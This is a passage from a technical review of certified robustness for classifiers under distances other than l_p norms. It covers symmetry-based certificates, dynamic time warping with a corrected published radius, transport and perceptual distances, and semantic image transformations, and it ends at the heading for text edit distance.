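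Researchers have replaced the dot products in attention with negative squared distances, which gives a Lipschitz bound that does not depend on the size of the input, though according to the same review it still depends on the sequence length. LipsFormer, a modified transformer, replaces every component that lacks a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz certification to image models with billions of parameters, but these models do not use attention.

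### Fitting one ball inside another

Suppose a verifier has proved that the class is constant on a set S around x. Any ball that fits inside S is then certified too, whatever distance defines it. The largest radius that this argument can give is

```
e = the infimum of d(x, x') over all x' outside S.
```

Every x' with d(x, x') < e belongs to S, since otherwise the infimum would be at most d(x, x'). If d is hard to compute, any function that never exceeds d can replace it in the formula, and the resulting e is still valid but may be smaller. The conversions between l_p norms given earlier are a special case.

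The argument fails when some input outside S is at distance zero from x, because e is then zero. This happens for every bounded S if the distance ignores uniform changes in brightness, because a large enough change produces an input outside S that is still at distance zero from x.

### Using symmetries of the model

A group of transformations contains the identity, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. All rotations form a group, but rotations by at most three degrees do not. A classifier f is invariant under a group G if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in G and every input x.

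Suppose an invariant classifier is constant on the norm ball of radius r around x. Then it is also constant on the larger set of all x' with

```
min over g in G of ||x − g·x'|| ≤ r.
```

The proof uses the g that attains the minimum. Then g·x' is in the norm ball, so f(g·x') = f(x), and f(x') = f(g·x') by invariance. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) proves this for any certified set, not only norm balls.

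A two-input linear model with margin x_1 − x_2 + 1 is unaffected by uniform changes in brightness. At (1, 1), its margin is 1 and its l_∞ radius is 1/2. The input (5.3, 5.2) is 4.3 away in l_∞, but subtracting 4.25 from both coordinates brings it within 0.05 of (1, 1), so the certificate covers it.

With randomized smoothing, both the underlying classifier and the majority vote must be invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that Gaussian noise preserves invariance under rotations, reflections, translations and reordering of points. They also derive the best certificate that follows from invariance and the estimated class probability alone. This certificate can be much stronger than the one from the simple argument above, but the two are nearly the same when the noise is small.

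### When the correct output moves with the input

In some tasks, transforming the input should also transform the output. For example, if a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it. A model f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x and transformation g, where g may act differently on inputs and outputs. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves every output unchanged.

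Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, define robustness for such tasks. They want an input distance that is the same for all symmetric versions of x' and never exceeds the original distance d. The largest such function is

```
min over g in G of d(x, g·x').
```

This follows because any function γ with the two properties satisfies γ(x, x') = γ(x, g·x') ≤ d(x, g·x') for every g, so γ is at most the minimum of d(x, g·x') over all g. For point clouds, this minimum is the distance that remains after the best reordering, rotation and translation. For graphs, it is the graph edit distance, the number of edges to insert or delete after the best renumbering of the nodes.

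They compare outputs only after undoing the transformation. A prediction is robust with radius ε and tolerance δ if, for every x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε and every g in G,

```
D(f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x')) ≤ δ.
```

For an equivariant model, g⁻¹·f(g·x') = g⁻¹·g·f(x') = f(x'), so the condition becomes standard robustness. An existing certificate for an equivariant model therefore also proves the stronger property. For instance, a certificate that covers a limited number of changes to a graph's adjacency matrix also holds for graph edit distance. Deciding whether two graphs are within a given edit distance is NP-hard, but the certificate doesn't require this computation.

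Schuchardt and colleagues also let insertions and deletions have different costs, which makes the distance asymmetric. They tested this on a model that classifies the nodes of Cora-ML, a citation network. Raising the cost of inserting an edge greatly increased provable robustness at the same budget, while raising the cost of deleting one had almost no effect. This suggests that the model is more vulnerable to added edges.

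For molecules, they used Kumar and Goldstein's method from *Center Smoothing*, which returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy inputs. Unlike the proof of the margin certificate, the proof for this method needs metric axioms, but only for the output distance. Suppose a ball of radius t around the smoothed output at x contains more than half of the noisy outputs at every allowed x'. Then the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs at x' has radius at most t and shares an output with the first ball. By symmetry and the triangle inequality, the two centres are at most 2t apart.

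The resulting bounds on changes in the predicted forces were, on average, 2 to 13 times smaller than the models' average test errors. However, the certified perturbations were at most 2 femtometres, about 1/50,000 of an ångström, while chemical bonds are typically 1 to 2 ångströms long. Schuchardt and colleagues present these guarantees mainly as protection against measurement and simulation errors.

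The task must have the same symmetry as the model. Ignoring rotation makes sense for cell nuclei but not for handwritten digits, because 6 and 9 would become indistinguishable. Rotating an image on a pixel grid also usually requires interpolation, so a network designed to be equivariant may be only approximately equivariant.

### Dynamic time warping

To define dynamic time warping (DTW) exactly, take two series x and x' with n values each. A warping path is a list of matched positions (i, j) that starts at (1, 1) and ends at (n, n). Each step increases i, j or both by one, so every value in each series has at least one match. The distance is

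```
DTW_p(x, x') = min over warping paths of (Σ |x_i − x'_j|^p)^(1/p).
```

A window b usually restricts matches to positions with |i − j| ≤ b. When b = 0, only positions at the same time can match, so DTW equals the l_p distance. Widening the window never increases the distance. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (Lemire, 2008) gives a recursive calculation whose running time grows with n·b.

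The following three series, adapted from Lemire's counterexample, show that DTW is not a metric. The window is 1 and p = 2.

```
X = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
Y = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
Z = (0, 1, 1, 1, 0)

DTW(X, Y) = 1,   DTW(Y, Z) = 0,   DTW(X, Z) = √3
```

Y and Z differ but are at distance zero, because the single 1 in Y can match all three 1s in Z. The triangle inequality fails because √3 is greater than 1 + 0. With longer runs of ones and wider windows, the left side grows without limit while the right side stays at 1. Lemire proves that multiplying the right side by min(2b + 1, n)^(1/p), which is √3 here, restores the inequality. For p = ∞ this factor is 1, so the ordinary triangle inequality holds.

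How often violations occur depends on the kind of data. Lemire cites a study that found none in about 15 million triples of voice recordings. In his own test of random walks, 15% of triples violated the inequality for p = 2 and 20% for p = 1.

The symmetry argument does not apply to DTW. Shortening a run of equal values loses its original length, so warping has no inverse. With a limited window, applying two allowed warps in sequence can also produce one that is not allowed. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) therefore certify an l_2 ball and look for a DTW ball inside it.

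### The Keogh lower bound

The comparison needs a function that never exceeds DTW and is easier to analyse. For each position i, let low_i and high_i be the smallest and largest values of x within b positions of i. These limits form an envelope around x. The Keogh lower bound measures how far x' lies outside it:

```
c_i = distance from x'_i to the interval [low_i, high_i]
LB(x, x') = √(Σ c_i²)
```

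For p = 2, LB ≤ DTW because every warping path matches each x'_i to at least one x_j within the window, and that x_j lies between low_i and high_i. The match therefore contributes at least c_i² to the sum, and adding these contributions over all i gives the bound.

The bound discards information about the order of values. For x = (0, 1, 1, 0) and a window of 1, the envelope runs from 0 to 1 at every position. The series (1, 0, 0, 1) lies inside it, so LB = 0, although the DTW distance is √3.

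### From an l_2 certificate to a DTW certificate

Liu and colleagues study anomaly detectors, which score each stretch of a recording and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. These scores can be unbounded, so a few extreme values could dominate an average over noisy copies. Their smoothed detector therefore uses a percentile of the scores, by default the median.

If the input moves by at most r in l_2, this median stays between two percentiles of the scores at the original input, at levels Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ). For r = σ, these are about the 16th and 84th percentiles, so an alarm cannot disappear within distance σ if the 16th percentile is above the threshold. The method estimates the percentiles from 1,000 noisy copies, with 99.9% confidence.

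The transfer lemma then applies the comparison argument with the Keogh bound:

```
e = the infimum of LB(x, x') over all x' with ||x − x'||_2 > r.
```

If DTW(x, x') < e, then LB(x, x') < e, so x' lies in the l_2 ball and the decision stays the same. Liu and colleagues include inputs at exactly distance e by assuming that LB is strictly smaller than DTW for different series. This assumption fails when one series is constant. Lemire shows that DTW then equals the l_p distance, and the Keogh bound around the constant series has the same value. Requiring DTW(x, x') < e avoids the assumption.

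### Checking the published radius

The infimum has a simple formula. Let Δ_i be the larger of high_i − x_i and x_i − low_i, and let R = √(ΣΔ_i²). For any x', the difference |x_i − x'_i| is at most Δ_i + c_i, so the triangle inequality for l_2 gives

```
||x − x'||_2 ≤ R + LB(x, x').
```

If ||x − x'||_2 > r, then LB(x, x') > r − R. When r > R, the infimum is therefore at least r − R, and it is exactly r − R because an x' that leaves the envelope at every position in proportion to Δ_i gives equality. When r ≤ R, the infimum is zero.

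Liu and colleagues print a different value for r > R:

```
√(M² + r² − R²) − M,   where M is the largest Δ_i.
```

Their proof puts all movement outside the envelope at one position, the one with the largest Δ_i. Spreading the movement over several positions gives a smaller distance to the envelope. For x = (0, 1) and a window of 1, both Δ_i are 1 and R = √2. With r = 3, the infimum is 1.59, but the printed formula gives 1.83.

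The printed value decreases as M grows and equals r − R only if M = R. But if x_i differs by M from a value within its window, that value also has a Δ of at least M, so R ≥ √2·M. The printed formula therefore exceeds the infimum whenever the envelope has nonzero width.

DTW can be larger than the Keogh bound, so this alone does not disprove the published theorem. An eight-value example does. Let the window be 1, r = 5.6, and

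```
x  = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1)
x' = (2, −1, 2, −1, 2, −1, 2, −1).
```

Here R = √8 and M = 1, so the printed radius is 3.94. Matching each interior value one step out of phase gives a DTW distance of at most √15 ≈ 3.87, so x' lies inside that radius. Its l_2 distance from x is √32 ≈ 5.66, just outside the certified l_2 ball of radius r = 5.6. A detector with a linear score can have its threshold 5.63 from x in the direction of x'. Its median-smoothed version satisfies the theorem's conditions for this r but makes different decisions at x and x'. The safe value r − R is 2.77.

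This example uses the standard definition of DTW. Liu and colleagues describe a path of exactly T pairs for series of length T, which would match each point only with the point at the same time step in the other series and make DTW equal to the l_2 distance.

The paper's appendix also gives a formula for other l_p norms. It takes the radius of the largest l_p ball around x that fits inside the envelope, subtracts the p-th power of that radius from r^p, and takes the p-th root. Every series touches its own envelope at its maximum, so that radius is always zero and the formula always returns r. This cannot be right either, because (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) are at DTW distance zero but l_2 distance 1.

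### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors, COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS, on eight datasets, including spacecraft telemetry, server loads and credit-card transactions. By default, they used stretches of 50 time steps, a window of 4 and σ = 0.5.

Both r − R and the printed formula are positive exactly when r > R, so the error does not affect the reported share of inputs with a non-zero certificate. But the printed formula can overstate the radii by a factor of up to R/M, which for 50 time steps is at most √50, or about 7. The reported mean radius for DeepSVDDTS on the water dataset was 0.189, so the corrected mean could be as low as 0.027.

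Some reported radii also conflict with the stated settings. With 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the lowest percentile the method can bound from below is about the 0.7th. This limits r to about 2.46σ, or 1.23 for σ = 0.5, and neither formula can return a radius larger than r. But the reported maximum radii reach 2.35, so either those runs used other settings or the figures are wrong.

The share of inputs with a certificate ranged from 10.6% to 99.9%. The highest share was for COUTA on credit-card data, where smoothing reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.192 to 0.003. A high certified share is therefore not evidence of good detection, since a detector that finds almost no anomalies can be very stable. For COUTA on the server data, widening the window from 2 to 10 reduced the certified share from 82.8% to 71.1%, as expected, since a wider envelope increases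 R.

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with perturbations of up to 1.0 in DTW distance. The table gives F1 scores, including those for a smoothed detector designed for l_p robustness.

| Dataset | No defence, no attack | No defence, attacked | l_p defence, attacked | DTW defence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
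| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The largest gain over the l_p defence was 18.7 percentage points, from 0.761 to 0.948 on UCR-1, which the paper's abstract reports as "18.7%". The DTW certificate cannot explain this gain, because the formula for e assigns a radius to a decision without changing the decision. The gain must come from other differences between the two defences, perhaps the percentile smoothing or the denoising step. The attack was also larger than 0.816, the maximum radius reported for COUTA at the default settings.

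The F1 scores are point-adjusted, so a detector gets credit for a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any point in it. Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detector*, criticise such adjustments as heuristic.

### A Lipschitz certificate for DTW

A model designed for DTW can avoid the l_2 ball. The maxima of two series differ by at most their DTW distance, because every warping path matches the largest value of one series to a value no larger than the other's maximum. The same bound holds for the minima. A first layer that computes either the maximum or the minimum therefore has Lipschitz constant 1 under DTW, for every window and every p.

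Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a recording's maximum exceeds 3. A recording with maximum 2.2 has a margin of 0.8, so the margin certificate gives a DTW radius of 0.8, with no sampling and no loss from the width of an envelope. But the detector cannot recognise an anomaly that leaves the maximum unchanged, such as a missing heartbeat. A more useful model would need a first layer that keeps more information about the recording but still has a small Lipschitz constant under DTW.

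## Image changes that keep the meaning

If a black greyscale image has one white pixel, moving that pixel one place to the right changes its old position from 1 to 0 and its new one from 0 to 1. This change has size 2 in l_1, √2 in l_2 and 1 in l_∞. Moving the pixel to a far corner instead gives the same three sizes, because l_p norms don't depend on where pixels are. A distance that matches what people see has to depend on pixel positions, and often on the image's content as well.

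### Transport distance

Transport distance, also called Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance, measures how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into another. Each move counts as the amount of brightness times the number of pixels it travels, and the distance is the smallest possible total. Moving the white pixel by one place gives a distance of 1, and moving it by 20 places gives a distance of 20. The two images must have the same total brightness.

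Transport distance comes from a norm on the change, though not an l_p norm. Suppose that brightness moves in steps between horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. A flow lists the net amount that passes between each pair of neighbours, and its size is its l_1 norm, the sum of the absolute amounts. The distance from x to x' is the size of the smallest flow that turns x into x'. Whether a flow does this depends only on the difference x' − x, so the distance does too. Multiplying the difference by a number a multiplies the distance by |a|. Adding the flows for two differences gives a flow for their sum, which proves the triangle inequality. Transport distance is therefore a norm on changes that sum to zero, and within that space its balls are convex and symmetric.

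For a linear classifier, the radius is again the margin divided by a dual norm, as long as pixels stay in range. Moving t units from pixel i to its neighbour j changes the score by t·(w_j − w_i), so the dual norm is the largest difference between the weights of adjacent pixels. The model g(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 − 1 has a margin of 0.5 at (0.7, 0.1). Its two weights differ by 1, so its transport radius is 0.5. Moving 0.5 from the first pixel to the second gives (0.2, 0.6), which lies on the decision boundary. The l_1 radius at the same input is only 0.25, because the l_1 ball also contains images in which the first pixel gets darker without the second getting brighter.

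Deep networks are harder to certify. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) notes that many proof methods start from an interval for each pixel, which works poorly for transport distance. Suppose a digit is drawn with 100 white pixels, each next to a dark one. A budget of 1 lets any one white pixel move by one place, so the interval for every white pixel must run from 0 to 1. The smallest box enclosing the ball therefore contains the blank image. Linear bound propagation could avoid the box, since it needs only the minimum of a linear function over the ball.

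*Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) presents the first certified defence designed for the Wasserstein distance. It uses randomized smoothing, but adds random flows between neighbouring pixels instead of random changes to each pixel. The Wasserstein distance between two images equals the smallest l_1 norm of any flow that turns one into the other, so an l_1 certificate for flows is also a Wasserstein certificate. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses the same change of variables, from pixels to flows, for a certification method and an attack.

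Transport distance suits small local movements better than movements of the whole picture. Shifting a digit made of 100 white pixels by one place gives a transport distance of 100. A limit that allows this shift also allows moving ten pixels by ten places each, which can turn one digit into another.

### Measuring a change by its parameter

A shift or a rotation has a natural size of its own, such as the number of pixels or degrees. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, use this size as the distance. They write a transformation as a function g(x, ε) of an image x and a list of parameters ε, and define

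```
d(x, g(x, ε)) = ||ε||_p.
```

Images that g cannot produce from x have a distance of ∞, so they lie outside every ball. If several parameter values give the same image, as when a blank image rotates, the distance uses the smallest one. The distance is often asymmetric. For example, brightening a photograph until its light areas turn pure white destroys detail that darkening cannot restore. When the distance is asymmetric, the certificate covers only images that x can turn into, as with dirt on a lens.

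Some transformations have finitely many settings, so every one can be tested. Mohapatra and colleagues do this for shifts by whole pixels and for positions of a square patch that hides part of the image, which takes about a second or less per image. Rotation angles and colours vary continuously, so testing individual values cannot cover them all. A network that classifies an image correctly when it is rotated by 30° and by 30.00009° could still fail at an angle in between.

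For continuous parameters, their tool, Semantify-NN, puts g in front of the network as extra layers and verifies a ball in the space of parameters. A change of contrast ε_c and brightness ε_b, with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1, needs only two ReLUs per pixel:

```
z = (1 + ε_c)·x + ε_b
g(x, ε_b, ε_c) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)
```

Hue works similarly. As the hue moves around the colour wheel, the red, green and blue values follow piecewise linear curves, and each curve is a sum of a few ReLUs.

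The extra layers encode that all pixels change together. A uniform brightness change doesn't affect the earlier model's margin, x_1 − x_2 + 1. Without the extra layers, however, a tool that gives each pixel a separate interval would certify the model at (1, 1) only for brightness changes below 1/2.

The table shows average certified sizes for one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with hue converted to degrees. The last column gives the smallest harmful change that a grid search found, which is an upper bound on the true radius.

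| Change | Interval per pixel | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Saturation (scale 0 to 1) | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness (scale 0 to 1) | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Rotation | – | 0.008° | 10.7° | 30.8° |

The averages are over 200 images with randomly chosen target classes. Ruling out one wrong class is easier than ruling out all of them, so the radii for full classification robustness could be smaller.

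### Why the range has to be split

Splitting the range of angles matters because one pass of a linear-bound verifier can certify a set only if the set's whole convex hull is safe, as in the earlier example with the points −1 and 1. For rotations, the hull includes the average of a digit and its rotated copy, which shows the two overlaid. With a large enough angle, the hull can contain images of a different class, and then no single pass can certify the whole range.

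Explicit splitting cuts the range into pieces and verifies each one, so the computation grows with the number of pieces. Rotation would need about 40,000 pieces, because each original pixel affects a given output pixel only within a narrow range of angles, where its influence can rise steeply. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore add implicit splitting, which computes the range of every hidden unit on each small piece, merges these ranges, and builds one set of linear bounds from them. For the rotation figures, they used explicit pieces of 0.5°, each divided into 100 implicit pieces.

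### Tighter bounds for rotation and camera motion

Semantify-NN bounds the sines, products and maxima in the rotation formula one at a time, and the errors add up. A method called DeepG instead treats each output pixel as a single function p(θ) of the angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, rebuilt it to run on graphics processors. Their version, Super-DeepG, finds a lower bound for each pixel in three steps:

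1. Compute p at a few sample angles and find the line aθ + b that stays below these samples with the smallest average gap.
2. Find a constant L such that the gap r(θ) = p(θ) − aθ − b changes by at most L per degree.
3. Cut the interval, of width W, into N equal parts with midpoints θ_i, and shift the line by a correction δ:

```
δ = min r(θ_i) − L·W/(2N)
p(θ) ≥ aθ + b + δ   for every θ in the interval.
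```

The first step alone doesn't prove that the line is a lower bound, because p could dip below it between samples. The third step rules this out, since every angle is within W/(2N) of a midpoint. With W = 1°, N = 250 and L = 0.5, the last term lowers the line by only 0.001 of the brightness range. The same procedure gives an upper line. Both lines depend on θ, so the verifier can still use the fact that all pixels rotate by the same angle.

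On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified rotations of up to 30° in either direction for 98 of 100 test images, which was every image the network classified correctly without rotation. On CIFAR-10, it certified rotations of up to 10° for 65 of 100 images, while the network classified 74 correctly without rotation. DeepG certified the same shares but took 211 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 0.4 seconds for Super-DeepG. Part of this speedup comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on a CPU.

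Larger images remain difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified rotations of up to 5° for 18% of images on a network not specially trained for rotations. FGV, its fastest competitor, certified 10% and ran out of memory with finer splitting. Cohen and colleagues did not run Semantify-NN, citing earlier results in which it was less precise than DeepG and slower than FGV.

Rotating a picture is different from turning a camera, which also changes the perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive certificates for cameras that view a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. Two pictures of the same plane are related by a homography, a map that keeps straight lines straight. For a camera that turns sideways by an angle ψ, their formula for the horizontal position simplifies to

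```
new position = f·tan(α + ψ),
```

where f is the focal length and α is the point's original angle from the camera's axis. The tangent grows without limit as α + ψ approaches 90°, so a Lipschitz bound exists only below that angle. This is no obstacle for turns of a few degrees.

Durand and colleagues certified only 25% of MNIST images, 7% of CIFAR-10 images and no German traffic signs for sideways turns of up to 5°. On MNIST the share fell from 76% at 1° to zero at 10°. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of images under camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% under rotations of 1°.

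They interpret these results as weaknesses of the networks. That is probably right in many cases, but a failed proof does not establish it, because their verifier is complete for the set described by the pixel bounds, which is larger than the set of real camera views. On the traffic signs, 178 runs also timed out. Splitting the range of angles further, which they call the usual remedy for large transformations, might raise the figures.

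The certificates cover images that a formula computes from one photograph, so they apply to new photographs only if the formula matches how the camera forms an image. Durand and colleagues assume a flat scene, known lens distortion and nothing blocking the view. They also need a rule for filling in parts of the new view missing from the original photograph. For turns of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, they certified 34% of images when they filled these parts with black and 42% when they repeated or mirrored the edge of the picture.

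*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends geometric verification to scenes where several objects undergo different transformations. Each kind of variation still needs its own formula, and some kinds, such as snow or ageing, have none.

### Neighbourhoods learned from data

A generative model can take the place of the formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a learned model G(x, δ) that changes an image according to a vector δ, for example by adding more or less snow. The neighbourhood is

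```
S(x) = all images G(x, δ) with δ in an allowed set, such as ||δ|| ≤ ε.
```

A verifier can treat G as the first layers of the network and check a ball of vectors δ, as in the cGAN benchmark. If it succeeds, the class is constant on S(x), including images that nobody has generated. But the proof leaves three things open:

- The generated images may not keep the correct class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* makes this an explicit assumption and considers only models that satisfy it.
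- Real variations may lie outside S(x). A generator trained on light snow may produce nothing that resembles a blizzard.
- If the generator reproduces x only approximately, S(x) may not contain x itself.

Enlarging the neighbourhood would partly solve the last two problems. Suppose that every real variation lies within l_2 distance η of some generated image in S(x). If a verifier proves that the class is constant on all points within η of S(x), the result also covers the real variations. The verifier only has to add a second perturbation, of length at most η, to the generator's output. The vague assumption about coverage then becomes a specific bound, η, which one can estimate from photographs, though a finite sample cannot prove that η is large enough for every real variation.

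Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, learn the neighbourhood without a generator. They take the 500 images most similar to x and find the directions in which these images differ most, with variances λ_1, λ_2 and so on. Randomized smoothing then uses Gaussian noise with variance σ²·λ_j in direction j. Dividing each direction by √λ_j turns this into ordinary Gaussian noise, so the standard l_2 certificate applies. If p is a lower confidence bound on the probability of the winning class, the method certifies an ellipsoid around x with

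```
half-length in direction j = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)·√λ_j.
```

The ellipsoid is long in directions in which similar images vary and short in the others.

The guarantee at x holds for a classifier that uses the noise shape computed at x for every input. Ordinary smoothing already gives every input the same noise, so this restriction changes nothing. Here, a deployed system that receives x' would normally compute a new shape from the neighbours of x', and the certificate at x does not cover that system's answer.

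A one-dimensional example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the underlying classifier returns A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. At x = 0, noise with standard deviation 0.5 gives A with probability 0.95 and a certified radius of 0.84. The point x' = 0.8 is inside that radius, but if the noise computed there has standard deviation 3, A gets only about 25% of the votes and the system returns B. Niazi and colleagues mention that Súkeník and colleagues showed that certificates can be unsound when the noise level depends on the input, unless the level varies slowly. Niazi and colleagues' own theorems show that the estimated shape approaches an ideal one as the number of neighbours grows, but this does not limit how fast the shape changes between inputs.

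The ellipsoid also has no thickness outside the directions that the 500 neighbours span. Images have thousands of pixel values, so a new photograph will almost never lie exactly in that subspace. The certificate therefore covers blends of known variations, but covering new photographs would again require something like the margin η.

For a network that detects smiles in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Niazi and colleagues report certified accuracy of 92% at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary Gaussian smoothing. Both figures come from 100 test images and count any certified radius above zero. The two methods also add noise of different strengths at the same σ, because σ multiplies √λ_j in their method and 1 in ordinary smoothing. In one example from a different experiment, on a network's internal features, noise at σ = 1 moved the input by 5.15 with the learned shape and by 90.27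 with the ordinary one. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, and their further tests with matched noise suggest that the choice of directions also matters.

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) applies a related idea to radar images, using generated views of the object instead of noisy copies. The method was more accurate under attack than ordinary randomized smoothing, but these results measure resistance to particular attacks and are not certificates.

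### Perceptual distances

Another approach is to have a function compare any two images and return a number that matches human judgement. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares images patch by patch. LPIPS, a widely used learned distance, passes both images through a trained network and compares the features in several layers. In the form given in *GreedyPixel* (2025), it is

```
LPIPS(x, x') = Σ_l w_l · (average over positions of ||φ_l(x) − φ_l(x')||²),
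```

where φ_l(x) contains the normalised features in layer l and the weights w_l are fitted to human judgements. DreamSim, a later distance, combines three large image models into one embedding f(x) and returns 1 minus the cosine of the angle between f(x) and f(x'). If the embeddings have length 1, this equals ½||f(x) − f(x')||².

Both formulas contain squares, so the triangle inequality can fail, as it does for squared Euclidean distance. Their square roots satisfy it if the weights are non-negative, because each root is then an l_2 distance between feature vectors. Two different images can still have distance zero if the network maps them to the same features.

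Certifying a classifier over a perceptual ball is easy when the classifier uses the same features as the distance. Suppose its margin is a linear function of the embedding f(x), with a weight vector of length 1. Two images at DreamSim distance t have embeddings √(2t) apart, so their margins differ by at most √(2t). A margin of 0.3 then certifies every image with t < 0.045. The proof uses only the length of f's output, so it would also work for an embedding that has nothing to do with human vision. The certificate is therefore useful only if the distance matches what people see, which is unproved.

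The main objection to this assumption is that a learned distance is itself a neural network, and an attacker can fool it in two ways. An invisible change to the pixels may produce a large distance, which puts a harmless image outside the certified ball. The learned distance may also be small between two images that look different, so that the ball contains images that belong to another class.

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested the similarity metric DreamSim on a dataset in which people had judged which of two images looked more like a third. DreamSim agreed with them in 96% of cases, but agreement fell to 46% after an attack that changed the third image by at most 0.5 in l_2, and to below 1% when the limit was 2.0. Ordinary editing can also move embeddings. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied nine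 common changes, including JPEG compression and blurring, to the inputs of six large image models and found that the embeddings often diverged. The paper sampled only five settings of each change, so its results may underestimate the largest movement and give no upper bound on it.

The reply of Ghazanfari and colleagues is to certify the distance as well. They trained a network called LipSim to imitate DreamSim, using only layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in l_2 and embeddings of length 1. If d is the resulting distance and v is a change to the first image, then

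```
|d(x + v, x') − d(x, x')| = |(f(x + v) − f(x))·f(x')| ≤ ||v||_2.
```

An invisible change can therefore alter the distance only slightly. The same argument certifies a comparison. If LipSim judges x to be closer to x_1 than to x_0, that judgement cannot change within an l_2 radius of

```
(d(x, x_0) − d(x, x_1)) / ||f(x_0) − f(x_1)||_2.
```

One version of LipSim agreed with people on 83% of comparisons. Its agreement was certified on 66% of them for changes of up to 0.14 in l_2 distance, and on 23% for changes of up to 0.42. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports better results than LipSim's from image models trained on attacked images, but their robustness is empirical, with no proof.

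LipSim certifies that its distance is stable within an l_2 ball of pixels. It does not certify a classifier's behaviour over a perceptual ball, but the two kinds of certificate can be combined. With a LipSim embedding, a pixel change of l_2 length r produces a distance of at most r²/2, so the perceptual ball of radius 0.045 contains every pixel change shorter than 0.3.

Lipschitz bounds do not help with the second failure. An embedding that maps every image to the same vector has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but the distance between any two images is also 0. Ruling out this failure would require a lower bound on the distance between images that people classify differently, and that bound depends on human judgements that no verifier has access to.

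### When the ball contains another class

An l_p ball can have the same problem, as with the photographs of a rose hip. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for images inside a certified ball whose correct class differs from the centre's. They studied an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% for l_∞ changes of up to 0.4. A change of that size can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.6, which leaves little of the original contrast.

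Researchers made 100 altered images automatically, by moving test digits towards similar digits of another class, and edited 50 more by hand within the same limit on the size of the change. Forty people then labelled the images, and at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The network kept the original label on 96% of the automatic images, roughly as certified. As a result, it matched the human labels on only 63% of the automatic images and 12% of the hand-made ones.

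The proof behind the 87% is correct, but the prediction should have changed on part of the ball, so a larger certified radius can make a classifier worse. At an l_∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every digit contains the uniformly grey image, so a classifier certified on all digits would have to give them the same label.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained for robustness did worse than an ordinary one on these images. When changes within the limit of 0.4 led people to give an image a new label, the ordinary network agreed with that label in 51% of cases, while a network known for its l_∞ robustness agreed in 8%. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits improved the robust networks' agreement with people, but those trained for large l_∞ changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

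The radius must still be chosen sensibly when the distance function changes. For one traffic-sign network, Mohapatra and colleagues certified an average hue shift of about 139°, enough to turn red into green or blue. Colour is part of a traffic sign's meaning, so a driver might not want a classifier to ignore such a change.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program with such a distance and one labelled example of each class could classify any new image perfectly by choosing the nearest example.

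However, alignment is a much stronger condition than a local certificate needs, which is only that the ball around x contains no image of another class. Two handwritten sevens can look very different and may be far apart under a useful distance. Rotating a handwritten digit by up to three degrees keeps it in the same class, although rotation angle is not an aligned distance. For less familiar distances, people can check a proposed radius by labelling images near the edge of the ball, as Tramèr and colleagues did for l_∞.

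## Edit distance on text

A typing error can change the length of a sentence, so two versions of a text may have different numbers of coordinates. Edit distance can still compare them because it counts the changes between them instead of subtracting one from the other.

### Levenshtein distance

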